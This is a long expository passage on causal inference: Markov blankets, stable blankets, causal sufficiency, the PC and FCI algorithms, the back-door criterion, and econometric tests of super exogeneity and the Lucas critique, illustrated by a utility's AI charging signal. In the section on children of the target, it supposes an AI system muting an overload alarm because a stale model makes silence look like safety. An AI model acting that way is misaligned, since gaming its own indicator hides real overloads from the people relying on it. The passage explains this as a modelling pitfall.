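Baker and Boult's rule starts from a particular set of evidence. One can also ask which variables would be worth observing if all of them were available. In his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, Pearl called a set of variables a Markov blanket of a target T if it makes T independent of all other variables in the model. A Markov boundary is a blanket from which one cannot remove anything. In a causal graph, the following variables always form a blanket:

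- the parents of T,
- the children of T, and
- the other parents of those children.

The proof takes a few lines. The probability of T = t given all the other variables is proportional to the joint probability, which is a product of factors. Only two kinds of factor contain t, the factor for T itself and the factors for its children. All others are the same whatever the value of t, so they cancel, and

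P(t | all other variables) = f(t) / Σ f(t′), with f(t) = P(t | parents of T) × Π P(c | parents of c),

where the sum runs over the possible values t′ of T and the product over its children c. The only variables in f besides t are the parents of T, its children and the children's other parents. Someone who knows these therefore arrives at the same distribution for T as someone who knows every variable in the model, and no method of prediction can gain anything from the rest.

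A variable's Markov blanket includes its children's other parents because each child is a collider between them and the variable. For example, when judging from wet pavement whether it rained, it helps to know whether a pipe leaked, since a leak could also have wet the pavement.

As an example of a Markov blanket, suppose that early each evening the utility measures whether the load on a neighbourhood's transformer is high (M = 1) or normal (M = 0). The signal and automatic charging affect overloads only through this load, so the arrows are X → M, U → M and M → Y. The old operators' logs also have the arrow U → X. The probabilities of a high load are as follows.

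| | U = 0 (owners decide) | U = 1 (cars charge on the signal) |
|---|---|---|
| With the signal | 5% | 50% |
| Without it | 2.5% | 12.5% |

An overload occurs on 40% of evenings with a high load and on no other evenings. This gives the same four overload risks as before. For example, automatic neighbourhoods with the signal have a risk of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The Markov blanket of Y is M alone, and the blanket of M is its parents X and U and its child Y.

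### Duplicate sensors

A target can have more than one smallest blanket. Suppose the utility fits two meters to the transformer, both always show the true load, and the model contains their readings M1 and M2 in place of M. Once either reading is known, the other adds nothing to the prediction of Y. So {M1} and {M2} are both Markov boundaries, although the pair does help predict Y.

The property that fails here is called intersection. If Y is independent of M2 given M1, and of M1 given M2, intersection would imply that Y is independent of M1 and M2 jointly. Verma and Pearl note that intersection holds when every combination of values has positive probability. Here the two meters never disagree, so some combinations have probability zero. If each meter occasionally erred independently of the other, the boundary would be unique and would usually contain both readings.

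The choice between duplicates matters if conditions change, even though the old data gave no reason to prefer either. If the second meter later sticks at "normal", a model based on it will put the risk of an overload at zero every evening, while a model based on the first meter will still work.

### Finding a blanket in data

If the graph is unknown, an algorithm can use independence tests to look for a Markov blanket. Dimitris Margaritis and Sebastian Thrun published a simple algorithm for this, grow-shrink, in 1999. It starts with an empty set S. In the growing phase, it adds any variable that depends on the target given the current S, until none is left. In the shrinking phase, it removes any variable that is independent of the target given the rest of S.

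In the old operators' logs, with U recorded and Y as the target, the algorithm first adds the signal X to the set, because overloads are more common with it (5.6% against 4.2%). It adds U next, because U changes the risk on signal evenings from 2% to 20%, and then M. It then removes X, which carries no further information about overloads once U and M are in the set, and removes U for the same reason, leaving only M, which is the right answer.

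The algorithm finds the Markov blanket if the independence tests give correct results, which no finite sample guarantees, and the distribution is faithful to some graph. The contest with two fair coins violates faithfulness. The prize is independent of each coin alone, so the growing phase adds neither coin and the algorithm returns an empty blanket, even though the two coins together determine the prize. Interpreting the output as the target's parents, children and children's other parents also requires assuming that no common causes are missing from the data.

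If the operators had not recorded U, the algorithm would still return {X, Y} as the blanket for M. That blanket would be correct for the recorded variables, but the output would not show that the most important cause of high loads was missing.

### One query under one distribution

Once the load is known, U doesn't help predict an overload. A high load leads to an overload 40% of the time in both kinds of neighbourhood, whether the old operators, a coin flip or the AI system determined the signal. A model with only X, M and Y is therefore enough to predict overloads from measured loads.

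But the AI system has to decide whether to send the signal before there is any load to measure, so it needs a prediction of M, and U belongs to the blanket of M. The true probability of a high load under intervention is

P(M = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 27.5%,

and 40% of this is the familiar 11%. If the logs lack U, they give 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 14%, and 40% of this is 5.6%. The mistake from the original example has come back in full, one arrow further up. A verifier that used the blanket of Y to justify dropping U would approve the signal just as before. Forecasts over many evenings ask for even more, because the model must then predict the future values of the blanket itself.

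A blanket found in data also depends on the distribution of that data. Suppose that a utility's logs come only from neighbourhoods where owners decide. U is then constant and therefore independent of everything, so grow-shrink will leave it out of the blanket of M as well. The model's prediction of high loads on 5% of signal evenings will be correct until the owners switch to automatic charging, when the figure becomes 50%.

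Measurement error can also make U relevant again, even for the easier query. M screens off U because M is the actual load. Suppose the meter is wrong on one evening in ten, at random. On signal evenings, a high reading then means an overload risk of 13% in neighbourhoods where owners decide and 36% where cars charge automatically, because most high readings where owners decide are errors. Real blankets often consist of readings, and a small error rate is enough to break the independence.

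### Children of the target

Parents and children of a target are equally good for prediction as long as nobody intervenes. Suppose an alarm sounds on 90% of evenings with an overload and on 5% of the others. The alarm is a child of the overload variable Y, so the blanket of Y is now the load and the alarm. On a high-load evening, silence reduces the probability of an overload from 40% to 0.04/0.61, or 6.6%.

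If someone now mutes the alarm, this intervention on the child deletes the arrow from Y to the alarm. Silence is then no longer evidence about Y, and the risk on an evening with a high load is 40% again. A model fitted to the old data will still estimate 6.6%, which is below a limit of 8%. If an AI system could mute the alarm itself and chose its actions by this model, muting would look like an excellent way to prevent overloads. Raising or lowering the load does not cause this problem, because the risk at a high load stays 40% as long as the transformer itself is unchanged.

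Niklas Pfister and colleagues defined the stable blanket in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2021). They add the interventions to the graph as extra nodes, with arrows to the variables that each intervention directly changes. No intervention may act directly on the target. From the full set of predictors, they remove every child of the target that an intervention directly changes, along with all descendants of those children. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining predictors that makes the target independent of the other remaining predictors.

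This is enough because conditioning on all the remaining predictors blocks every path from an intervention to the target. If the path first reaches a remaining predictor and leaves it along an outgoing arrow, that predictor blocks it. If it leaves against an incoming arrow, it reaches a parent of that predictor. This parent cannot be the target, or the procedure would have removed the predictor. For a similar reason, the parent must be one of the remaining predictors, so it blocks the path. If the path first reaches a removed variable, it must pass through a collider to get to the target, because the removed variable is a descendant of the target and the graph has no cycles. The collider and all its descendants have been removed, so the collider blocks this path too. The distribution of the target given the stable blanket is therefore the same whether or not the interventions take place.

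In the example, the stable model keeps the load but leaves out the alarm. If no intervention could affect the alarm, the model would include it too and predict better. Without it, on ordinary evenings when the alarm works, the model gives 40% where 6.6% would be correct. As with super exogeneity, somebody has to specify the class of interventions in advance, and anyone who does not think of muting will keep the alarm in the model.

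### Are blankets in the world or in the model?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats Markov blankets roughly as physical boundaries that can be discovered. If they were, physical facts might determine which variables a model can leave out. In his free energy principle, organisms and other self-organising systems minimise free energy, which is a bound on how surprising their sensory inputs are. A Markov blanket of sensory and active states separates each system from its environment, and the inside and outside influence each other only through these states. Researchers have applied the idea to the limits of the mind, to living systems and to the Earth's climate.

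Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that treating a Markov blanket as a real boundary confuses a model with what it represents. They distinguish Pearl blankets, which are sets of nodes in a scientist's model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries. A scientist who uses Pearl blankets performs "inference with a model", while work on Friston blankets concerns "inference within a model", where the organism itself is taken to be a model of its environment. The mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish whether Friston blankets exist. Proponents of Friston blankets can keep the original concept, which has no metaphysical consequences, or add metaphysical premises, in which case their metaphysical conclusions depend on those premises.

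Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, agree but want a more forceful critique. They argue that neither kind of blanket is enough to settle whether the mind extends beyond the body. A more sympathetic reply holds that no one should expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that a theory may rely on auxiliary assumptions without becoming a mere instrument. This is a fair defence of the free energy principle as a research programme, but it concedes that the definition of a blanket does not pick out the boundary by itself, which is the point that matters for omitting variables.

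In the transformer example, whether M is a blanket for Y depends on which variables the graph includes. M is a blanket in a graph where the load is either high or normal. But transformers tolerate brief peaks far better than long ones, so a more detailed graph of the same transformer would have a node for the duration of the peak. If automatic charging produced longer peaks, M alone would no longer screen off U from Y in that graph.

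### Measuring the leaks

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, wants a definition of a living system's boundary that is useful for AI safety. He accepts that no real boundary is perfect and measures how far it falls short. He splits the complete state of the world at each time t into four parts: the environment E, the interior V (which he calls the viscera), and a boundary with a passive part P and an active part A. The environment mainly controls the passive part, for example the eyes, and the interior mainly controls the active part, for example the hands. There are two kinds of leakage:

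Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

A prime marks the state one step later, and Agg combines the steps, for instance by average or maximum. I is conditional mutual information. In the first line, it measures, in bits, how much knowing the environment improves the prediction of the interior and the active boundary when the system's current state is already known. If both quantities are zero, information crosses the boundary only through the channels for perception and action. Critch calls a boundary with low leakage an "approximate directed Markov blanket", where "directed" means that these two channels are separate.

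*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) gives airborne viruses as an example of infiltration, and proposes to define violations of a person's boundary as infiltration across their Markov blanket. But the amount of infiltration is a poor guide to harm. If a coin toss outside influences the interior so that it matches the toss 60% of the time, infiltration is 0.029 bits per step. If an outside event occurs once in a thousand steps and always destroys the interior, and nothing else destroys it, infiltration is only 0.011 bits per step. Taking the maximum over time does not help, because each step's figure is already an average over everything that might happen. Harm can also come through the blanket itself, which does not count as infiltration, and one commenter on the post observed that it is not very reassuring to know that an attacker can only use the channels one has accounted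 for.

The measure also depends on a distribution over histories of the world. If a pattern glides through an otherwise empty computer simulation, almost any division of that world into an inside and an outside will show little leakage, because hardly anything happens that could leak. Testing whether the pattern has a robust boundary requires including histories in which something hits it. The modeller chooses which hazards to include, and an omitted hazard adds nothing to the measured leakage.

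### An agent that moves

Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presents an objection that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a causal graph of the physical world, with nodes for places and times, one can draw a Markov blanket around an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path. But most agents respond to what they encounter. If a grasshopper may jump left or right, no fixed set of nodes contains the grasshopper and only the grasshopper. Waiting to see where it jumps doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the distribution before anyone learns the values. One could instead give the grasshopper its own node at each moment, wherever it is, but then the model already contains the grasshopper and no blanket is needed to find it.

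John Wentworth replied that the argument only works against what he calls structural blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a graph in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes two groups of variables conditionally independent. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is one example. It is a well-defined function of the physical state, though a complicated one because the surface keeps moving. Demski soon marked his post as "no longer endorsed" and referred readers to this reply. He later explained that he had unnecessarily assumed that blankets must relate nicely to a causal model.

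The retraction left a problem open. Wentworth suggested that the naive picture was still missing something about where the agent is, since anyone who knows which function of the variables is the blanket presumably already knows the agent's location. Demski disagreed, because one can know that skin temperature and similar quantities form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. But he saw a drawback in Wentworth's answer. Without the connection to a causal graph, it may no longer be possible to distinguish inputs from outputs, and Critch wanted a boundary to make that distinction. One suggestion in the discussion was to build a high-level causal model whose interventions correspond to interventions on the physical one. Rubenstein and colleagues' conditions for causal consistency describe when such a correspondence holds, but checking them requires both models.

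### The circularity

Ordinary Markov blankets have the same difficulty. A blanket makes its target independent of everything else in the model, so it can only make a variable irrelevant if the model already contains that variable. To show that M screens off U from Y, a modeller needs a graph that includes U, or data in which someone recorded U. The modeller can then delete U and work with the smaller model, as Baker and Boult do when they prune a network. This method is sound, but it only simplifies an existing model. It does not protect against leaving out a relevant variable that nobody thought of, because the proof that variables outside the blanket add nothing covers only those that have a factor in the product.

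The modeller can try to argue from the mechanism instead. An engineer might say that a transformer heats up according to the current that flows through it, no matter who draws the current or why. If this is right, the load screens off habits, prices, apps and every other influence on charging, including those that nobody has listed. This claim rests on physics and is much stronger than any independence test could support, but it only covers variables that act through the load. Hot weather raises the load because people turn on their air conditioning, and it also makes the transformer cool more slowly. The same load is therefore more dangerous on a hot evening, so M is not a blanket for Y, and a graph that omits the weather does not show this.

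## Causal sufficiency and the back-door criterion, 1991 to 2010

So hot weather is a common cause of high loads and overloads. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, put common causes at the centre of a theory of how to learn causal graphs from data. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, first published in 1993, they call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if every common cause of two or more variables in the set is either in the set or has the same value throughout the population.

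A variable is a common cause of two others only if it affects each of them by a route that does not pass through the other. In the old operators' logs, U (whether most cars in a neighbourhood charge automatically on the signal) is a common cause of the signal X and the overload Y, so {X, Y} is not causally sufficient. If the operators had tossed coins to decide when to send the signal, U would have affected only Y, and {X, Y} would have been sufficient. It would also be sufficient in logs only from neighbourhoods where owners decide, because U never varies there. So causal sufficiency depends on where the data come from and how the operator chose the actions. An AI system that sent more signals on hot evenings would make the weather a common cause of signals and overloads, even if human operators had never taken the weather into account.

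### Which causes can become noise

Causal sufficiency matters because it supports the causal Markov condition, under which each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of all other variables in the set except its effects. When this condition holds, variables that are d-separated in the graph are conditionally independent in the distribution. Spirtes and colleagues do not assume the condition for sets that are not causally sufficient.

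They use an electrical circuit to show what a model can leave out. Line 3 carries current only if lines 1 and 2 both do. Someone switches on line 1 in 50% of trials and, independently, line 2 in 40%. An observer who cannot see line 2 finds current in line 3 in 40% of the trials with line 1 on, and in none of the others. Line 3 now seems to behave randomly because the omitted line 2 acts as noise, but a model with only lines 1 and 3 still correctly predicts what happens when someone switches on line 1.

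Now suppose that line 2 also lights a lamp. A model of line 1, line 3 and the lamp, with a single arrow from line 1 to line 3, implies that the lamp is independent of line 3. But when line 1 is on, the lamp is lit exactly when line 3 carries current. Omitting line 2 is no longer harmless, because line 2 affects two of the variables in the model, line 3 and the lamp.

Spirtes and colleagues prove more generally that the causal Markov condition must hold if each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise, and the noise terms are independent of one another. A modeller can therefore omit any number of causes, as long as each affects the modelled variables through only one of them. For example, whether a resident is on holiday affects overloads only through the load, so it can be included in the load's noise term. The definition of causal sufficiency requires much less than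 Kłopotek (2018) suggests in *Too Fast Causal Inference under Causal Insufficiency*, which describes it as the case in which no significant influence is missing.

A common cause need not be a physical mechanism. In a 1903 example from the statistician Udny Yule, half of fathers and sons have some attribute, but only a tenth of mothers and daughters do, and neither line inherits it. When the two records are pooled in equal parts, 43% of the children of parents with the attribute have it too, against 30% of all children. Spirtes and colleagues suggest treating whatever determines a case's group as an unmeasured common cause. The charging logs pool two kinds of neighbourhood in the same way.

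### A false edge

Spirtes and Glymour published the PC algorithm, which takes its name from their first names, Peter and Clark, in 1991. It assumes causal sufficiency, the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, and learns a graph from independence tests. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe its steps:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
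2. Delete the edge between two variables if they are independent given some set of other variables, and store that set.
3. Wherever A and C each have an edge to B but not to each other, draw A → B ← C if B is not in the set that separated A from C.
4. Orient further edges where the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider.

Suppose a town records ice cream sales and violent crime but not temperature. Sales and crime are dependent, and no recorded variable removes the dependence, so the PC algorithm leaves an edge between them. Under causal sufficiency, this edge can only mean that sales cause crime or crime causes sales, and neither is true.

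The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) keeps the other assumptions but drops causal sufficiency. For the same records, it returns sales o–o crime, an edge with a circle at each end. A circle means that the data do not determine whether that end should have an arrowhead. Sales may cause crime, crime may cause sales, or they may have a hidden common cause. If FCI can establish a hidden common cause, it draws an arrowhead at both ends.

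It can do so for the charging signal if there are records of two evenings. Let a coin decide on each signal, let habits stay the same, and let the data contain the signals X1 and X2 and the overloads Y1 and Y2 from many neighbourhoods, but not U. The two overloads are dependent whatever else one knows, because both depend on U. Monday's signal is independent of Tuesday's overload, so Y1 must be a collider, and the edge between the overloads needs an arrowhead at Y1. Tuesday's signal is likewise independent of Monday's overload, which requires an arrowhead at Y2. The result of FCI is

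X1 o→ Y1 ↔ Y2 ←o X2,

which correctly shows that the overloads have a hidden common cause. PC uses only ordinary arrows, so one of the two heads has to go, and the graph then shows one overload causing the other.

A missing common cause can also produce a false edge between two variables that do not share it. Suppose that Monday's overload weakens the transformer, which adds an arrow from Y1 to Y2. Monday's signal affects Tuesday's overload only through Monday's overload, but no test on the recorded variables can show this. Without conditioning on Y1, X1 and Y2 are dependent through the chain X1 → Y1 → Y2. Conditioning on Y1 blocks the chain but opens the path X1 → Y1 ← U → Y2, on which Y1 is a collider. PC therefore keeps an edge between X1 and Y2, although neither directly causes the other and they share no hidden cause. Spirtes and colleagues prove that an "inducing path" connects two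 recorded variables if and only if no set of other recorded variables d-separates them. On such a path, every recorded variable between the ends is a collider, and every collider is an ancestor of one of the ends.

FCI needs more tests because it does not assume causal sufficiency. In a causally sufficient set, if any variables d-separate X from Y, then the parents of X or the parents of Y do so, which keeps the search short. This no longer holds when common causes are missing. Averin and colleagues note that in the worst case, FCI's running time can grow faster than exponentially with the number of variables, and that early mistakes in the tests can spread through the graph. Kłopotek constructed an example in which FCI, as printed in the 1993 book, returns wrong arrows, and proposed a correction.

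FCI can determine very little from the original logs, which contain only X and Y. The signal may cause overloads, the two may share a hidden cause, or both may be true. This result is correct, but it does not provide the number a verifier needs.

### The back-door criterion

Verifiers rarely need the whole graph. They may need the effect of only one action on one outcome, and for this Pearl introduced the back-door criterion in 1993. A set of variables Z satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if

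- Z contains no descendants of X, and
- Z blocks all the paths from X to Y whose first arrow points into X.

If both conditions hold, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where the sum is over the values of Z. This is the adjustment formula from the charging example, and the criterion states which variables it may use. Paths that begin with an arrow into X carry association that X did not produce. Once Z blocks them, the dependence of Y on X that remains within each value of Z is the effect of X. And because no variable in Z is a descendant of X, intervening on X leaves P(z) as it was.

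In the old logs, the only such path is X ← U → Y, and U blocks it. Adjusting for U therefore replaces the logged 5.6% with the correct 11%.

Adjusting for the best predictor can easily violate the condition about descendants. The transformer's load M is the Markov blanket of Y in the graph without the weather, but it is also an effect of the signal. Given M, the signal makes no difference to the overload risk, which is 40% at a high load and zero otherwise. The load was high on 12.25% of all logged evenings, so adjusting for M gives a risk of 4.9% with or without the signal, and the signal would appear to have no effect.

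### One effect or every pair

Causal sufficiency requires that no two variables in the model share a hidden common cause. The back-door criterion requires only that the modeller can block the paths that confound one particular effect, which is often possible without measuring the common cause.

Suppose that the operators never knew U. They worked from a list of risky neighbourhoods, compiled by an inspector who classified three-quarters of each type correctly. They sent the signal with probability 0.8 to neighbourhoods that were not on the list and 0.2 to those that were. The logged overload rate with the signal is then 8.3%, which is still too low. The only back-door path is X ← list ← U → Y, and the list blocks it. With the signal, the risk is 6.5% off the list and 15.5% on it, and half of all neighbourhoods are on it, so the adjusted risk is

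0.5 × 6.5% + 0.5 × 15.5% = 11%.

The modeller gets the right answer without recording U. But the list, the signal and the overloads are not causally sufficient, because U affects both the list and the overloads. PC would wrongly draw an edge between the list and the overloads, even though listing a neighbourhood does not overload its transformer.

But the modeller has to know that the operators used only the list. If they also drove past and counted the charging points, an arrow would run from U to X that bypasses the list, and the adjusted figure would be wrong. The criterion can show that a set of variables is enough only by assuming that the graph is right, which it cannot test.

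### Pearl's challenge to the econometricians

When Pearl turned to econometrics, he asked many econometricians two questions about super exogeneity, the strongest of the 1983 definitions. The first was what they could do only if they knew that a variable was super exogenous. The second was whether they could decide if a variable was super exogenous given a complete economic model with every parameter known to ten digits. Pearl recalls in his unfinished 2010 draft that some replied that the concept was ambiguous and no longer mattered. Others called the 1983 paper one of the most important in econometrics but said that a proper answer would take volumes.

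His own answer is that super exogeneity is the absence of confounding, as the back-door criterion defines it, and that one can write it as

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

Anyone with a causal graph could then check it by looking at the graph, and anyone who could run an experiment could compare the two sides. He wonders whether a couple of pages might have replaced the 1983 paper.

Pearl thinks the difficulty began with the "data generating process", the starting point for Hendry and his colleagues. They define it as a joint distribution of the observed variables. In the charging logs, that distribution determines the statistical 5.6% but not the structural 11%. Pearl notes that Hendry equated the process with a structural equation in 1987 but soon returned to probability densities.

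He also attacks a textbook version of the definition, in which x is exogenous if the parameters of P(y | x) do not appear in P(x). Whether x meets this definition depends on how the distribution is written. With two yes-or-no variables, nothing is exogenous if one uses the probabilities of their four combinations, since every parameter of P(y | x) then also appears in P(x), but everything is exogenous if one uses P(x) and the two conditional probabilities, since no parameter then appears in both. This is a good objection to the textbook but a weaker one to the 1983 paper, whose definition requires only that some suitable division of the parameters exist and so does not depend on the notation. The charge that the paper confuses structural and statistical parameters is more serious, because the paper's formal conditions apply to whatever parameters of interest the analyst names and do not require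 that these describe the effect of an intervention.

### What the econometricians want from exogeneity

Pearl wrote that no economist had objected to his criticism, and that he could not tell whether they agreed or were confused. Hendry continued to use the 1983 definitions. In *Granger Causality* (2017), Hendry was mainly concerned with whether a relation survives changes elsewhere in the system. Pressing the brake stops a car unless someone has cut the brake cable, so the stopping system is not invariant to that intervention. Economic policy can even change what causes what. Under the gold standard, movements of money determined interest rates in the participating countries, while under floating exchange rates, interest rates can affect the flow of money between countries.

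The brake example does not fit Pearl's equation well. A randomised trial with intact cars would show no confounding between braking and stopping, but it would provide no evidence about cars with cut cables.

In *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (2010, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2014), White and Pettenuzzo treat confounding and invariance separately. They begin with a system of causal equations, as Pearl would, and call the causes conditionally exogenous if they are independent of the noise given some covariates W. The covariates must not be effects of the causes, a condition similar to the back-door criterion's rule about descendants. Conditional exogeneity makes it possible to estimate the causal coefficients from data. The coefficients on W help with prediction but have no causal meaning.

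For invariance, they add a condition called recursivity, under which the current policy has no effect on the public's behaviour within the same time step. To see why this helps, leave out the noise and the past, and let the load be Y = b + cZ and the discount be Z = d + eY. Solving the two equations gives

Y = (b + cd) / (1 − ce).

The load depends on the utility's rule (d and e) unless c = 0, in which case Y = b under every rule. For the charging signal, c = 0 requires time steps so short that a signal affects the load only in the next one.

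White and Pettenuzzo say that recursivity removes the problem raised by Lucas. They argue that recursivity is realistic because the public does not need to know the policymaker's rule, and because people in economic experiments seldom reason their way to a full equilibrium. But their proof holds the public's coefficients fixed while the rule changes, and in Lucas's examples those coefficients change with the rule. Recursivity removes the rule's influence within a single step, but people can still learn over many steps.

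They also drop the weak exogeneity requirement of an earlier framework for policy analysis by Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998). This loses some precision but lets them handle systems like the cobweb market, in which a stability condition links the parameters of the two equations.

### The claim tested on the charging signal

One half of Pearl's claim is easy to prove. If the signal is super exogenous for a class of interventions that includes setting it from outside, then P(y | x) must stay the same when someone sets it. Once the signal is set, P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)), so the two were also equal before the intervention, which means there is no confounding.

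The converse fails, even if no operator changes habits. Suppose that the careful operators, with their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, work half of the shifts, and a second crew with the opposite preferences works the rest. Their biases cancel, and the logged risk with the signal is 11%, as Pearl's equation requires. When the second crew retires, the logged risk falls to 5.6% and the equation no longer holds. The back-door path X ← U → Y is open the whole time, so Pearl's graphical criterion is not met under either staffing arrangement. The criterion is therefore stricter than the equation he gives for it.

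Deployment is a harder case for Pearl. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each signal is sent, so there is no back-door path and P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)) = 11%. The signal is then super exogenous by both of Pearl's tests. But when the AI system goes into regular use, owners switch to automatic charging, and the risk with the signal rises to 18.2%, as before.

In Hendry's terms, changing the process that generates the signal has changed the conditional model. Even though the trial had no confounding, the signal is not super exogenous for a class of interventions that includes sending it regularly for months. It may be super exogenous for a class that includes only a few extra signals.

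In White and Pettenuzzo's framework, the change would be a delayed effect of policy. If the model includes U and an equation for how past signals change it, the coefficients can stay the same while the risk rises. If U is left in the noise, past signals influence the noise and conditional exogeneity fails.

Pearl could answer that the two figures are risks under different interventions. The 11% is the risk under do(X = 1) on one evening, and the 18.2% is the risk after someone has set X to 1 on many evenings in a row. A graph with a node for each evening would have arrows from earlier signals to U, and the coin tosses would leave the effect of the whole sequence unconfounded too. On this view, the original graph needs more arrows but no new causal concept. But such a trial would contain almost no data on the long sequence, since a fair coin produces 30 signals in a row about once in a billion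 attempts.

These descriptions are compatible, but they lead to different checks. Pearl's suggests an experiment that assigns some neighbourhoods to months of regular signals and others to none. Hendry's suggests looking through old records for times when the utility changed how often it sent signals, and checking whether the risk on signal evenings stayed the same.

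## Testing super exogeneity and invariance, 1988 to 2026

In most tests of super exogeneity, an econometrician searches historical data for a change of policy, as Hendry's account suggests. The econometrician first looks for a break in the process that generates the input, then checks whether the conditional model, which gives the outcome for a known input, breaks too. If only the input's process has changed, the relation has held through at least one change of the kind that worried Lucas.

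In the example of the evening discount on electricity, raising the average discount from 5 to 10 cents shifted the regression line for the load by 15 kilowatts. Econometricians look for such a shift. It equals (β − γ) times the change in the average discount, where β is owners' response to the discount they expect and γ is the slope of the line. There is therefore no shift to find if β = γ or if the average discount never changed.

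Hendry proposed a test of this kind in 1988, and he and Robert Engle published another in 1993. Nobody observes the average discount directly if it varies over time, so Engle and Hendry estimated such averages with a model of the input, added the estimates to the conditional model and tested whether their coefficients were zero. They used estimates of the input's changing variance in the same way.

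In all these tests, invariance is the null hypothesis, which is kept unless the data contradict it. The significance level is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. If power is low, a relation that depends on policy will usually pass as invariant.

### Money demand

Economists have often applied these tests to the demand for money, the amount people and firms choose to hold in cash and current accounts. Money is convenient for spending, but it loses value through inflation and earns less interest than other assets. If people decide how much to hold by forecasting inflation and interest rates, a change in how these variables behave should also change the money demand equation.

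Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, uses a simple model to show how policy gets into an estimated coefficient:

p = bs + c × (expected p in the next period) + noise,

s = μ × (s in the previous period) + noise.

Here p is the logarithm of the price level and s is the logarithm of the money supply. The numbers b and c describe people's behaviour, and μ describes policy. People who know μ expect the money supply to be μs in the next period, μ²s in the one after, and so on. Adding up the effects on today's price gives bs(1 + cμ + c²μ² + …), so if cμ is below 1,

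p = bs / (1 − cμ) + noise.

If b and c both stay at 0.5 while μ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the coefficient on s falls from 0.91 to 0.67. A break in the money supply process should therefore come with a break in the price equation.

In 1992, Carlo Favero and Hendry looked for such a pair of breaks and found only one. The money supply process had changed, but a money demand equation with constant coefficients fitted the whole period. They concluded that people did not have rational expectations, which are forecasts that correctly use the actual process.

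In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) built a database of all articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper, and classified each by its nature, the context of the citation and any evidence it gave on the critique. Virtually none contained empirical support for the critique. In their own example, super exogeneity tests on UK money demand gave evidence against it, as did numerous studies of other economic relations.

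*An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) reached a similar conclusion by meta-analysis, a statistical comparison of published results. Some studies seemed to support the critique, but this support disappeared after the analysis discounted models with questionable specifications.

### Why the tests may have missed the breaks

Farmer accepted these results for the sake of argument and looked for explanations that preserve rational expectations. One is that people need time to learn. After a policy change, they may forecast by a rule of thumb and correct it as they see how prices behave. The coefficients would then drift instead of breaking on the date of the change, and an econometrician looking for a break on that date could easily miss the drift.

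Farmer preferred another explanation. If c is large enough in a model like the one above, rational expectations and market clearing allow many different paths for prices. Next period's price then depends on this period's price, this period's money supply and an arbitrary random term, and the coefficients involve b and c but not μ. A change in μ therefore does not change the equation, even though everyone forecasts rationally. If he is right, Favero and Hendry drew the wrong conclusion about expectations, but the equation may still be usable for policy, unless a new policy also changes which of the possible paths people expect.

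A simpler possibility is that the relations did break and the tests were too weak to detect it. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, investigated this with a real-business-cycle model, in which shocks to things like technology make the economy fluctuate. He verified that the critique was quantitatively important in the model, but the super exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples, and most macroeconomic samples are small.

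Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a further reason. They simulated an American economy in which households and firms look ahead and the central bank sets interest rates. For the first 82 quarters, the bank responds weakly to inflation, with a coefficient of 0.4. For the next 61, the coefficient is 1.5, and the bank also responds more strongly to output and changes interest rates more gradually. Lubik and Surico based this change on the Federal Reserve's own change around 1980. They kept the parameters for households and firms fixed, so any other break in the simulated data had to come from policy.

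They then proceeded as an econometrician who does not know the true model would. They regressed inflation on its own past and on past output, and output on its own past and the past real interest rate, and tested whether the coefficients differed between the two periods. They repeated this 20,000 times. They used separate simulations without a policy change to set critical values that kept the false alarm rate at 5%.

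The Chow test is a standard method for such comparisons. It measures how much the fit improves if each period has its own regression, relative to the average noise over both periods. In the simulations, the tougher policy changed the coefficients and also made the economy less volatile. The standard deviation of the noise in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65, but averaging the variances over both periods gives a standard deviation of about 1.25. The Chow test therefore compares any misfit in the second period with a noise level nearly twice as high as the true one, which makes the change in the coefficients harder to detect.

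The table gives the share of simulations in which the super exogeneity test rejected invariance, first with an ordinary Chow test and then with a version that rescales each period by that period's noise. Since policy affected the coefficients, a perfect test would have rejected every time.

| Equation and sample | Ordinary test | Corrected for the change in noise |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 82 and 61 quarters | 2% | 11% |
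| Inflation, 82 and 61 quarters | 9% | 46% |
| Output, 150 quarters in each period | 3% | 11% |
| Inflation, 150 quarters in each period | 15% | 76% |

The ordinary test had power below 5% for output, which is worse than rejecting at random one time in twenty. The correction helps a great deal for inflation but much less for output, where power does not rise above 11% even with 75 years of simulated data. Lubik and Surico suggest that policy may have only a small effect on the output equation.

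The correction also matters less for other policy changes. The noise fell partly because the weak policy, like Farmer's second explanation, allowed many equilibria, while the tough one allowed only one. When Lubik and Surico instead raised the coefficient from 1.5 to 2.5, both policies allowed only one equilibrium and the noise changed little. The corrected test then detected the change in the inflation equation 23% of the time, against 21% for the ordinary test, so low power is a problem even when the noise stays almost constant.

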